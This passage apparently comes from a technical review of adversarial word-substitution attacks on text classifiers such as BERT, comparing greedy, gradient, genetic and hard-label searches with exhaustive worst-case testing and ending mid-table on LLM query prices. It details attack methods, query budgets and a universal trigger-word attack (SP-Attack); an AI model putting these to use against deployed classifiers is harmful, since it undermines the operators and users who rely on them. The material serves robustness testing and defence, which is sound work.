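There is a condition under which greedy search cannot do very badly. Let T be a set of word positions, and let f(T) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attack can reach by replacing only words in T. Adding a position can never lower f, because the attack may always leave the extra word as it was. The function f is submodular if a new position i helps a larger set no more than it helps a smaller one:

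f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B) whenever B contains all of A

If this property of diminishing returns holds, a greedy search that adds the most useful position in each round achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in f for the same number of positions.

Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, applied this theorem to attacks on text. They showed that finding the best set of positions is NP-hard in general, so no known method always finds it efficiently. They also proved that f is submodular for simplified versions of two older kinds of network. One is a convolutional network, which reads a text through small windows, with the restrictions that the windows don't overlap and the output weights aren't negative. The other is a recurrent network, which reads word by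 word, restricted to carrying a single number forward with positive weights.

Ordinary networks need not satisfy the condition, because they respond to combinations of words. In the invented review, f is 0.20 with no replacements, 0.30 if the attack may replace "simple", 0.20 if it may replace "quietly", and 0.60 if it may replace both. Allowing the attack to replace "quietly" adds nothing to f on its own but adds 0.30 if the attack may already replace "simple", which violates diminishing returns. BERT computes its representation of each word from the other words in the text, and that design does not rule out such effects.

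Even where the condition holds, the guaranteed rise in the score may not be enough to change the label. Suppose the wrong label's score starts at 0.10 and the best possible replacements would raise it by 0.50, to 0.60. Greedy search must then raise it by at least 0.32, but that could leave it at 0.42 and the answer unchanged. TextFooler also does less than the theorem assumes, since it ranks the words only once and never reconsiders a substitute it has chosen. Lei and colleagues themselves got better results by using gradients to pick five words and replacing them jointly than by replacing one word at a time.

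### Using gradients

With white-box access, an attack can estimate the effect of every possible swap without trying any of them. The model turns each word into a vector e before processing it. The loss is a number that rises as the score for the correct label falls, and its gradient g_i shows how the loss responds to small changes in the vector at position i. If word b replaces word a at that position, then

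estimated rise in loss = g_i · (e_b − e_a)

HotFlip uses this estimate, which Ebrahimi and colleagues point out takes little computation. One ordinary run of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to rank all 600,000 possible swaps for a text of 20 words and a vocabulary of 30,000. To combine r swaps, HotFlip uses a beam of b texts and computes new gradients after each swap, which takes roughly b × r runs and as many backward passes. With a beam of ten and two swaps, that is about 20 of each, whereas measuring every swap directly would take about 12 million queries.

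The formula is accurate only for small changes, however, and replacing a word can change its vector a lot. The estimates may therefore rank a swap that has little effect above a damaging one, so the attack has to run the model on the altered text to check whether the label changes.

A greedy attack can also rank words by their gradients instead of by the effect of deleting them. When Yoo and colleagues did this on film-review sentences, the average number of queries fell from 29 to 14 and the success rate rose from 17.0% to 19.8%.

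### Searching with a population

A genetic algorithm keeps many altered texts at once and combines the promising ones. In the attack of Alzantot and colleagues, the algorithm picks a random word in each text and replaces it with the most damaging substitute. It then creates new texts by mixing the replacements from pairs of existing ones, and it is more likely to choose texts that are closer to causing an error. This attack could change the label of the invented review. If the algorithm picks "quietly" first, the only substitute is "softly", and the new text can stay in the population even though its score is slightly worse. If it then picks "simple", the most damaging substitute is now "plain", and the label changes.

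The number of queries this attack needs is roughly the number of generations times the population size times the number of substitutes. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, gives settings of 20 generations, a population of 60 texts and 8 substitutes, so the maximum is about 9,600 queries for each text attacked.

Yoo and colleagues tested whether the extra work helps by running several searches against one BERT classifier on the same 500 film-review sentences. They repeated the test with three sets of permitted substitutes, built from adjusted word vectors, from WordNet, and from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks word meanings into basic units. Each table cell gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of queries. Particle swarm optimisation is another population method, which also copies swaps into each text from the best texts found so far.

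| Search | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random order | 17.6% (12) | 53.4% (24) | 48.8% (49) |
| Greedy, deletion ranking | 17.0% (29) | 54.0% (40) | 53.6% (59) |
| Greedy, comparing all swaps | 20.6% (35) | 59.4% (69) | 78.6% (214) |
| Beam of eight | 21.8% (175) | 65.8% (303) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% (516) | 65.6% (1,063) | 80.0% (1,670) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 65.4% (2,078) | 82.4% (2,039) |

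The population methods did no better than beam search in two of the three sets of permitted substitutions and only slightly better in the third, and they took several times as much computation. The gap between TextFooler's kind of search and the best one was under 5 points with word vectors but almost 29 points with HowNet. A quick search therefore estimates worst-case accuracy reasonably well for some sets but poorly for others, and the tester cannot tell which without also running a slower search.

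The choice of permitted substitutes affected success more than the choice of search. For the greedy search that compares all swaps, taking substitutes from HowNet instead of word vectors raised success by 58 points, more than any change of search did with the same set of substitutes.

GAversary, a recent genetic attack, changed both the search and the rules for substitution. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) report that GAversary, in its best case, cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it only to 27.6%. Like the older attack, GAversary uses 60 texts and up to 20 generations. But it chooses substitutes that fit the four words on either side, with no limit on similarity and no check on the part of speech, and it changed nearly twice as many words as BAE. In one of the paper's examples,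 "green grapes" becomes "green apples". Since beam search and the genetic algorithm did about equally well under the same conditions, much of GAversary's advantage probably comes from its looser rules.

### Searching when only the answer is visible

Hard-label attacks have no scores to guide them, so they usually begin with a heavily altered text that already causes an error and then work back towards the original. (Testers of large language models sometimes get round the lack of scores by asking the model to state its confidence.)

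*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) set the pattern for later attacks. Its attack picks 30% of the word positions at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes. For a 20-word sentence, this stage replaces at most six words, so it needs at most six queries. The attack then tests which original words can be put back individually without undoing the error. It restores these words one by one, starting with those that recover the most similarity to the original text, and stops when the next one would undo the error. A genetic algorithm then improves the resulting text.

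Later attacks kept this start and changed the second stage. Guo and colleagues argue that most of them are still greedy, because they settle each position and never return to it. Their attack, LBA, uses random sampling instead. It repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes a random synonym for it. The probability of accepting the proposal depends on how often changing that position has accompanied an error so far, and on the quality of the proposed text, which combines similarity, the number of changed words, grammar and fluency. LBA queries the model only if it accepts the proposal. It can return to a position and sometimes accepts a proposal that looks worse, so it may find combinations that a greedy search would have ruled out.

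Guo and colleagues allowed 50, 100 or 150 queries for a film-review sentence and between 400 and 1,000 for a full review. These limits include the queries for the random start. The table gives their results for BERT on film-review sentences.

| | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all hard-label attacks | 90.7% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Words changed by the 2020 attack | 31.0% | 27.2% | 24.1% |
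| Words changed by HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| Words changed by LBA | 14.0% | 12.4% | 12.1% |

All the hard-label attacks have the same success rate because they share the same random start, which causes the error. LBA improves on the others by changing fewer words, especially with only 50 queries. Many of its successes may still be invalid, since volunteers gave the expected label to only 70.4% of its altered sentences.

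A stricter limit on the number of changed words makes success rates much lower and more informative about the search. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) allowed 1,000 queries per text but counted an attack as successful only if it changed at most 10% of the words and kept sentence similarity at 0.9 or higher. For a 20-word sentence, the 10% limit makes R equal to 2. Against a small convolutional classifier, the best of seven hard-label attacks succeeded on 36.5% of short film reviews.

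OASIS runs three of those attacks one after another. Each starts again from the original text with whatever queries are left, and the chain stops at the first acceptable success. This raised the success rate to 52.3% with the same total query budget. So for at least 15 in every 100 texts that the classifier had answered correctly, the best single attack missed an acceptable damaging version. Against a version of DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, the success rate rose only from 43.8% to 44.8%.

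Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to differences in how the attacks search. They chose the chain by testing candidate sequences on a separate set of film reviews. It differed from a chain of the three strongest attacks, which tended to succeed on the same texts. Against a fine-tuned language model on questions from Yahoo, the chosen chain succeeded on 56.5% and the chain of the three strongest on 49.5%. But the attacks also draw their substitutes from different sources, so some of the gain may come from a larger pool of words rather than better searching.

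If a tester uses one fixed permitted set, running several attacks and counting a text as wrong if any succeeds can only bring accuracy under attack closer to worst-case accuracy.

### Four attacks on one classifier

Xu and colleagues ran four attacks on the same BERT film-review classifier, which had an accuracy of 87.7% on unaltered reviews. They counted an attack as successful only if the automatic similarity score between the original and altered sentences was above 0.8. The accuracies under attack in the table follow from the success rates.

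| Attack | What it may change | Success rate | Accuracy under attack | Successes that changed one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Replaces or inserts words that BERT suggests | 41.3% | 51.5% | 66.6% |
| TextFooler | Replaces words with near neighbours among word vectors | 72.4% | 24.2% | 49.2% |
| CLARE | Replaces or inserts words, or merges two words into one | 90.0% | 8.8% | 66.2% |
| SP-Attack | Replaces one word with any of 50 chosen words | 93.5% | 5.7% | 100% |

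The classifier is the same in every row, yet its accuracy under attack ranges from about half to almost zero. Reporting only the BAE result would make the classifier look fairly robust.

The difference between BAE and TextFooler probably has little to do with how they search. Belde and colleagues list both among the attacks that rank words one by one and then replace them in order. But BAE normally requires a higher sentence similarity than TextFooler, so it rejects many swaps that TextFooler could use.

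In CLARE, a masked language model fills a gap that can replace one word, stand between two words, or replace a pair of words, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes. The altered text can therefore be longer or shorter than the original. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), which introduced CLARE, attributes the attack's high success rate with few edits to these three kinds of change. A set S(x) built from substitutions alone does not include inserted words or replaced pairs, so a classifier could be right on every text in the set and still fail against CLARE.

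SP-Attack has the strictest limit on the number of changes, R = 1, and the highest success rate, but it can choose replacement words much more freely. It uses gradients to prepare a list of 50 words that often change this particular classifier's answers, then tries them at any position, whether or not they are synonyms of the word they replace. A 32-word sentence, the average length in this test, gives 32 × 50 = 1,600 candidates. The attack samples from these until it finds 50 that change the answer or runs out of candidates, then returns the best one by similarity and fluency. TextFooler's rules exclude most of these swaps, so its lower success rate does not mean that it searched badly among the swaps it allows.

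The same attack can have different success rates in different studies. For TextFooler against BERT on film-review sentences, Jin and colleagues' accuracy figures imply a success rate of 86.6%, while Xu and colleagues found 72.4%. Each team trained its own classifier, and Xu and colleagues' similarity requirement probably also excluded some successes.

### How the query budget changes the score

The number of queries an attack makes matters as much as the rules. Guo and colleagues also ran TextFooler and TextBugger, both of which use the model's scores, against BERT on the same film-review sentences. TextBugger can misspell words as well as replace them.

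| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 32.6% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| TextFooler | 13.7% | 51.9% | 73.2% |

TextFooler's success rate rises more than fivefold between 50 and 150 queries, with the same classifier and the same permitted substitutions, because of how it searches. On a 20-word sentence, it uses 21 queries to score the original text and rank the words by importance, which leaves 29 of the first 50. A word can have up to 50 substitutes, so the attack may run out of queries before it has tried all of them for the most important word.

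This is also why the hard-label attacks, which have access to less of the model's output, reached 90.7% with 50 queries. They use no queries on ranking and change many words quickly. They also allow much heavier changes to the text than TextFooler does, so this is not a fair comparison of the search methods.

The query budget can determine which of two attacks looks stronger. TextBugger is well ahead at 50 queries but 10 points behind at 150. Yoo and colleagues found a similar reversal on film and business reviews, where attacks that begin by ranking the words led at small budgets but fell behind beam search at larger ones.

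## Testing every substitution on small classifiers

When the permitted set S(x) is small enough, a tester can run the model on every version in it instead of searching. This exhaustive enumeration gives the exact worst-case accuracy rather than only an upper bound.

### Counting the permitted versions

Suppose a text has L words, each word has k substitutes, and the tester allows at most R replacements. To build a version with exactly r replaced words, first choose which r positions to change. There are C(L, r) = L! / (r! × (L − r)!) ways to do this. Each chosen position then takes one of k substitutes, which gives k^r combinations. So there are C(L, r) × k^r versions with exactly r replacements, and adding up the cases from r = 0 (the original text) to r = R gives

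|S(x)| = sum over r from 0 to R of C(L, r) × k^r

If every word may change, R equals L, and by the binomial theorem the sum equals the earlier formula, (1 + k)^L. In practice some words have more substitutes than others, so Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, write the size of the full set as the product of the number of options for each word, counting the original word as one option.

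The table gives the number of versions of a 20-word sentence.

| Most words replaced (R) | 5 substitutes per word | 50 substitutes per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 4,851 | 476,001 |
| 3 | 147,351 | 142,976,001 |
| 4 | 3,175,476 | about 30 billion |
| 20 | about 4 × 10^15 | about 10^34 |

*SAFER* (2020) defines the permitted set in the same way and describes its size as growing exponentially with R. More precisely, there are k(L − r)/(r + 1) times as many versions with r + 1 replacements as with r. With 50 substitutes per word and L = 20, there are 50 × 19 / 2 = 475 times as many versions with two replacements as with one.

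The length of the text matters less if R is fixed. Doubling the length roughly doubles the number of versions to test for R = 1 and quadruples it for R = 2. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that exhaustive testing takes polynomial time for any fixed R, but the polynomial has degree R, so the time still grows steeply with length once R reaches five or six. With no limit on R, testing every version is impractical for all but the shortest texts. Jia and colleagues found that the film reviews in their data had a median of 10^31 permitted versions and a maximum of 10^271.

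### The 2019 experiment

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, compared an attack with testing every substitution on the same classifiers. The classifiers were very small even for the time. Each had one convolutional layer, then an average, then one to three simple layers that produced the scores. Some read whole words and classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The others read single characters and classified either the same sentences or AG's News stories.

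For the word networks, Huang and colleagues permitted synonyms from the Paraphrase Database that had the same part of speech as the original word. For the character networks, they permitted typing errors, in which each character could change to one particular neighbour on an American keyboard, so k was 1. The table gives the size of the largest permitted set in the test data.

| Most changes allowed | Film reviews, words | Film reviews, characters | News, characters |
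|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 206 | 722 |
| 2 | 674 | 21,116 | 260,282 |
| 3 | 5,136 | 1,436,026 | – |

The character figures match the counting formula exactly, with L = 205 for the film reviews and L = 721 for the news. For three typing errors in a film-review sentence, the sum is 1 + 205 + 20,910 + 1,414,910 = 1,436,026.

The word sets are much smaller, because no sentence had more than 48 possible swaps. The largest set had 674 versions. With up to two changes, 48 swaps would give 1,177 versions if each replaced a different word, but a version can't use two synonyms for the same word at once.

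Even so, testing every combination soon took too much computation. Huang and colleagues could not finish when they allowed four typing errors in film-review sentences, three in news stories, or six word substitutions.

The attack, HotFlip, tries only the swaps that its gradient estimates rank highest, so it can miss swaps that enumeration finds. One test sentence, "you've seen them a million times", was a negative judgement with 26 letters. Mistyping up to three of them gives 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 altered versions. HotFlip failed to change the network's answer, but enumeration found that changing "seen" to "sern" was enough to make it positive. A word-level network classified a film review saying that Hollywood "too rarely provides" such romps as positive, but switched to negative when "gives" replaced "provides". HotFlip missed that swap too, although there were at most 48 single swaps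 to try.

Huang and colleagues trained each kind of network in four ways. Normal training used the original texts. Random augmentation added randomly altered copies, and adversarial training added copies altered with HotFlip to be as damaging as possible. The fourth method used interval bounds, a technique for proving robustness without testing every version. Each cell below gives accuracy under the HotFlip attack, then worst-case accuracy, for up to three changes in film-review sentences and up to two in news stories.

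| Training | Film reviews, words | Film reviews, characters | News, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.3% / 69.8% | 36.5% / 10.3% | 75.4% / 65.1% |
| Random augmentation | 72.7% / 71.6% | 37.8% / 13.7% | 77.5% / 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 76.8% / 74.6% | 74.9% / 25.8% | 85.5% / 81.6% |
| Interval bounds | 77.2% / 76.5% | 73.1% / 73.1% | 87.1% / 87.1% |

The adversarially trained character network for film reviews is much less robust than its HotFlip result suggests. Its accuracy was 79.0% on clean text, 74.9% under HotFlip and 25.8% in the worst case. So about two-thirds of the sentences it classified correctly under HotFlip had another version that it would misclassify.

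In this experiment, HotFlip's estimate for word substitutions was nearly right, with a gap of only 2.2 points, between 76.8% and 74.6%. The dramatic figure comes from typing errors, so it isn't evidence that word-substitution attacks miss most of the damage.

### Why the gap grew with the size of the set

Worst-case accuracy depends on the single most damaging version of each text, and a larger set gives an attack more versions to overlook. Suppose each version that the attack skips has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an error. If the attack skips n versions, the chance that at least one of them is damaging is

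1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

That is about 5% for 5,000 skipped versions and almost 100% for 1.4 million. These numbers are only illustrative, because real versions are not independent and similar texts tend to get similar scores. But the percentage still rises with the number of skipped versions, which fits with the largest character set for film reviews being about 280 times the size of the largest word set.

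The word and character tests are hard to compare directly, though, because they also used different networks and different kinds of change. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) gives better evidence, because it tests one normally trained word network on three sets of permitted changes. All three sets allow up to two synonym swaps. The first also allows deleting up to two very common words, the second allows duplicating up to two words, and the third allows both.

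| Changes allowed besides synonyms | Accuracy under HotFlip | Worst-case accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 68.9% | 64.4% | 4.5 points |
| Duplications | 55.8% | 47.9% | 7.9 points |
| Both | 54.8% | 42.4% | 12.4 points |

Going from the second set to the third lowered worst-case accuracy by 5.5 points but accuracy under attack by only 1 point. The larger set contained many additional damaging versions, but HotFlip found few of them.

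The gap also depended on how the network was trained. The network trained with interval bounds had no gap on the film-review character set, which was just as large as before, because there were no damaging versions left for HotFlip to miss. Adversarial training widened the gap on the same data. Compared with normal training, it raised accuracy under HotFlip by 38.4 points but worst-case accuracy by only 15.5, probably because the network had learned to resist the particular changes that HotFlip tends to pick. On news stories, it narrowed the gap by raising worst-case accuracy more than accuracy under HotFlip.

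How close an attack comes to the worst case also depends on the quality of the attack. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) repeated the exhaustive check on character networks with one convolutional layer, allowing one character to be replaced by any other, deleted or inserted. A film-review sentence had up to 33,742 versions and a news story up to 85,686, far more than the 5,136 in the word experiment. Yet accuracy under a newer attack, Charmer, was less than 0.2 points above the worst case on all four datasets. For the most accurate news classifier, it was 62.20% under attack and 62.07% in the worst case. Allowing only one edit must have helped, because there were no combinations of edits for the attack to miss. With two edits, the exhaustive check ran out of time, so nobody knows how close Charmer came to the worst case.

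Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found that longer texts were more often robust, despite having more permitted versions. The news stories that passed the exhaustive check averaged 248 characters, and those that failed averaged 221. One changed character probably matters less in a longer text. The size of S(x) therefore predicts how much computation a test needs much better than it predicts whether the model will pass.

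### Exhaustive checks of BERT

Enumeration is also possible for BERT if both k and R are small. Yang and colleagues allowed at most five substitutes per word, taken from HowNet and ranked by the similarity of word vectors. They drew random samples of 200 test texts and checked every version with up to four replacements. They did this for BERT and for a BiLSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word in both directions. For sentence pairs, they altered only the second sentence. The table gives the share of texts for which the model classified every version correctly.

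| Texts and model | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Film-review sentences, BiLSTM | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| Full film reviews, BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | – |
| Full film reviews, BiLSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | – |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Sentence pairs, BiLSTM | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |

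Here too, the classifiers were more robust on longer texts. Full reviews averaged 215 words, review sentences 20, and the altered sentence in a pair 8. The low figures for sentence pairs may also reflect some invalid versions. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a single word, and HowNet's substitutes are often only loosely similar in meaning, so a substitution may change the correct answer. Enumeration finds every permitted version that changes the classifier's answer, but it doesn't check whether those versions should have been permitted.

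For a robust film-review sentence, the check on BERT took 0.24 seconds on average with one replacement and 46 seconds with four. For a robust full review, it took 3 seconds with one replacement, 4 minutes with two, and an hour and 47 minutes with three. Yang and colleagues left out four replacements for full reviews because the check would take too long.

### Any word in any position

Yang and colleagues limited the substitutes to a few synonyms. In a 2025 study in *Expert Systems*, Xu and colleagues instead allowed only one replacement, but the new word could be any word in the classifier's vocabulary. They then asked how often each word can change an answer.

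Take N sentences that the classifier gets right and a vocabulary of M words. For a sentence x and a word w, put w in each position of x in turn, which gives one altered text per position. Let A(x, w) be 1 if at least one of these texts changes the answer, and 0 if none does. Xu and colleagues define two measures from these values. The first, κ (kappa), belongs to a word and is the share of sentences that the word can flip:

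κ(w) = (1/N) × sum over x of A(x, w)

The second, ρ (rho), belongs to the classifier and is the share of sentence-word pairs that never flip:

ρ = (1/(N × M)) × sum over x and w of (1 − A(x, w))

There are N × M pairs, so the ones in the second sum add up to N × M and contribute exactly 1. That leaves

ρ = 1 − (1/M) × sum over w of [(1/N) × sum over x of A(x, w)]

The expression in square brackets is κ(w), so ρ = 1 − the mean of κ over the vocabulary.

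An invented example with four news stories and three words shows how this works.

| | "Linux" | "crowd" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business story | flips | – | – |
| Second business story | flips | – | – |
| World story | flips | flips | – |
| Sports story | – | – | – |

The κ values are 75%, 25% and 0%, with a mean of 33%, and 8 of the 12 pairs never flip, so ρ is 67%. But the sports story is the only one of the four that no word flips, so the worst-case accuracy is 25%. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) had already proved this kind of result for certain texts and networks, where replacing any single word with any other never changes the answer. A classifier can therefore have a high ρ and still fail on most of its texts, because an attacker needs only one successful substitution per sentence.

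Measuring κ exactly takes a lot of computation, even though R is only 1. Xu and colleagues cut BERT's vocabulary from about 30,000 entries to 20,000 by dropping punctuation marks and word fragments, but a 32-word film-review sentence still has about 32 × 20,000 = 640,000 versions. On a single Nvidia V100, checking every version took 415 seconds per film-review sentence and 720 seconds per news item. The totals were 115 GPU-hours for the film reviews and 197 for the news, which implies about 1,000 texts in each case.

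| BERT classifier | News | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 197 | 115 |
| Share of texts that 95% of words can flip, at least | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Share of texts that the top 0.1% of words can flip | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| Mean κ | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |

A ρ of 90.9% still leaves many words that can change a label. The average news item had roughly 1,800 words in the vocabulary that could change its label from some position, and the average film-review sentence had about 3,200. Nearly every word could change the label of at least one text. These numbers are high partly because the test tries each word in every position and doesn't require it to be similar to the word it replaces.

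### The gradient shortcut

Xu and colleagues also built a faster method, the efficient upper bound algorithm (EUBA), which tries the most promising swaps first and gives up when they stop working. For each sentence it works as follows:

1. Hide one word at a time behind a mask, run the classifier on each masked sentence, and compute the gradient at the masked position.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for every vocabulary word in every position, the logarithm of the score for the correct label. This needs no further runs of the model.
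3. Sort all the swaps by this estimate, lowest first, and run the classifier on them in that order. Skip any word that has already flipped the sentence, and stop after m failures in a row.
4. Sort the words by how many other sentences with the same label they have flipped so far. Try each remaining word in its most promising position, and again stop after m failures in a row.
5. Count every word that has not produced a flip as harmless to this sentence.

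The estimate in step 2 has the same form as HotFlip's. If s_i is the sentence with position i masked, g_i is the gradient there, and e_w and e_mask are the vectors for the new word and the mask, then

estimated log score = log F_y(s_i) + g_i · (e_w − e_mask)

EUBA counts a flip only after running the classifier on that exact text, so every flip it counts is real. Its only errors are flips that step 5 misses. Its value for each κ is therefore at most the true one, and since ρ is 1 minus the mean κ, its value for ρ is at least the true one. Like accuracy under attack, EUBA can overestimate the classifier's robustness but can't underestimate it. Raising m brings the estimate closer to the true value, and with no limit on failures the estimate is exact.

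With m = 512, EUBA used about 12,200 queries per film-review sentence, or 2% of the 640,000 that enumeration needs. It estimated ρ at 91.5% for news and 86.4% for film reviews, where the exact values were 90.9% and 83.8%. These errors are small relative to ρ but larger relative to the flips EUBA was trying to find. On film reviews, it found a mean κ of 13.6% out of a true 16.2%, so it missed about one flip in six.

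### Using κ to attack and to defend

SP-Attack tries the 50 words with the highest estimated κ. Once the list exists, an attack on a film-review sentence takes 470 queries on average, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. But preparing the list from 1,000 sentences takes about 12 million queries, so SP-Attack uses fewer queries in total only after roughly 12,000 attacks. The preparation also needs white-box access. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and leak it for anyone to use.

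SP-Defense retrains the classifier on altered texts that keep their original labels. In half of each training batch, it makes the single swap that the gradient predicts will be most damaging. In the other half, it chooses at random among leaving the text alone, swapping in a random word, and swapping in a word that is much more common in texts with a different label.

| BERT classifier | News, before | News, after | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after |
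|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.7% | 94.3% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| ρ on training texts | 91.5% | 97.4% | 86.4% | 99.8% |
| ρ on test texts | 90.1% | 94.1% | 77.2% | 83.1% |
| SP-Attack success rate | 82.7% | 33.7% | 93.5% | 61.8% |
| TextFooler success rate | 65.2% | 60.9% | 72.4% | 60.1% |

Over four datasets, SP-Defense raised BERT's ρ by an average of 14.6 points on training texts and 8.7 on test texts, and lowered SP-Attack's success rate by an average of 30.4 points. The test figures are more reliable because the classifier had been trained on altered copies of the training texts. On film reviews, ρ after the defence was 99.8% on training texts but 83.1% on test texts, and SP-Attack still succeeded on 61.8% of reviews. The benefit was also uneven, since SP-Attack's success rate against DistilBERT on film reviews was 73.2% before the defence and 73.4% after it.

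### When a flip is the right answer

κ counts every changed answer, including those that should have changed. If "never" replaces "always" in "this director always delights", a good classifier ought to switch from positive to negative, but κ("never") goes up and ρ goes down.

How much this matters depends on the task. In the news data, seven of the ten words with the highest κ were about technology, and "Linux" could flip 49% of the items. Xu and colleagues argue that containing the word "Linux" does not turn a sports or business story into a technology story, and that the classifier has probably learned a superficial association. That seems right, so κ is a useful measure of a real weakness in the news task. In the film reviews, most of the top ten were negative words such as "never", so an unknown share of the flips were correct.

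Xu and colleagues tested the influence of these words by deleting them from training sentences that contained them. This had little effect on accuracy for news and more for film reviews, although accuracy on the reviews stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words, so the rest of the text was enough to classify many sentences correctly. But deleting "never" from a sentence that already had it is a different change from putting it into one that didn't, and only human readers can judge how often putting it in reverses the meaning.

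Let c(w) be the share of a word's flips in which the correct label changed too. The corrected measure would be

ρ = 1 − mean of κ(w) × (1 − c(w))

If a quarter of all film-review flips were correct, for example, ρ would rise from 83.8% to about 87.9%. Nobody has measured c for these data. Annotators judged that 93% of SP-Attack's film-review examples kept their label, but they saw only examples that SP-Attack had selected for similarity and fluency. The flips used to calculate κ weren't selected this way, so c is probably higher than that figure suggests.

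100% is therefore the wrong target for ρ. A perfect film-review classifier would score less, since changing a single word sometimes reverses a review's verdict. A useless classifier that calls every review positive would score 100%, because no substitution could flip the reviews it gets right. Training can produce something close to this. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues pushed a film-review classifier too hard towards stable answers, its clean accuracy fell to about 56%, and always giving the same answer would have scored 55.7%.

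SP-Defense poses a milder form of the same risk, because it keeps the old label even when the new word reverses the meaning. Clean accuracy on film reviews hardly changed, so the classifier remained usable. To find out whether it had learned to ignore words like "never", a tester would need a second set of sentences in which changing one word should change the label.

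## Why testing every substitution fails for large language models

Most tests of large language models can't try every permitted version of a text because doing so would take too much computation. The number of versions grows very quickly with each extra replaced word, whichever model is being tested. Each query also takes far more computation on a large language model than on a small classifier.

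### The number of versions

If each word in a 40-word text, about the length of a short news item, has 8 substitutes, the counting formula gives 320 versions with one word replaced, 49,920 with two and 5,058,560 with three. Including the original, there are 5,108,801 texts to test for R = 3. If any number of words may change, there are 9^40 texts, or about 1.5 × 10^38.

The number of versions alone can make testing every substitution impractical, even on a tiny model. Huang and colleagues had to give up on news stories when they allowed three typing errors, which gives about 62 million versions of their longest story.

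Long texts also account for most of the testing. Huang and colleagues found that a minority of texts had extremely large permitted sets. An 80-word text with the same 8 substitutes per word has about 42 million versions with three replacements, eight times as many as the 40-word text. A tester who estimates from the average length of a text will therefore underestimate how much testing is needed.

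### The cost of each query

The exhaustive run on BERT by Xu and colleagues, which took 197 GPU-hours for the news items, gives a starting point for estimating the cost on a larger model. The computation for one run of a model grows roughly in proportion to its parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns in training. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 640 times as much as BERT, which has 110 million. The same test would then take

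197 × 70 billion / 110 million ≈ 125,000 GPU-hours

on the same kind of processor, an Nvidia V100. One V100 would need about 14 years.

This is only a rough estimate. Newer processors are much faster than a V100, and a 70-billion-parameter model would not fit in a single V100's memory. Most large language models process text from left to right, so they can reuse their computation for the words before the first change. This saves about half the work on the text when one word is replaced at a random position. BERT has to recompute the whole text for every version because it processes text in both directions.

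Xu and colleagues worked with news items averaging 43 words, and their timings imply about 1,200 BERT runs a second. The table applies that speed to the 40-word text and then multiplies the time by 640.

| Most words replaced (R) | Versions, with the original | BERT | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321 | 0.3 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 50,241 | 42 seconds | 7 hours |
| 3 | 5,108,801 | 71 minutes | 1 month |
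| 4 | 379,442,241 | 4 days | 6 years |
| 40 | 1.5 × 10^38 | 4 × 10^27 years | 3 × 10^30 years |

Each row shows the effect of using the larger model, and each column shows the effect of replacing more words. Allowing a third replaced word multiplies the work by 102, and allowing a third and a fourth multiplies it by about 7,600. Switching from BERT to the large model increases the work more than allowing a third word, but much less than allowing a third and a fourth.

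### Prices for the 40-word text

Most testers of large language models pay a company for each query instead of running the model themselves. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, with separate prices for input and output. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model that Anthropic recommends for tasks such as classification, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes as its most capable generally available model for technical fields, costs $8 and $40. OpenAI charges the same for comparable models. Its *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, and OpenAI has priced the cheap GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

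Suppose each query has 150 input tokens, about 70 for the text and 80 for the instructions and the list of labels. If the model replies with a label of at most 10 tokens, a query costs $0.00002 on Haiku 5.5 and $0.0016 on Fable 5.2. The figures in the last column of the table assume the model also writes 200 tokens of reasoning before the label, which raises the cost per query on Fable 5.2 to $0.0096.

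| Most words replaced (R) | Haiku 5.5, label only | Fable 5.2, label only | Fable 5.2, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1 cent | 51 cents | $3.08 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $80 | $482 |
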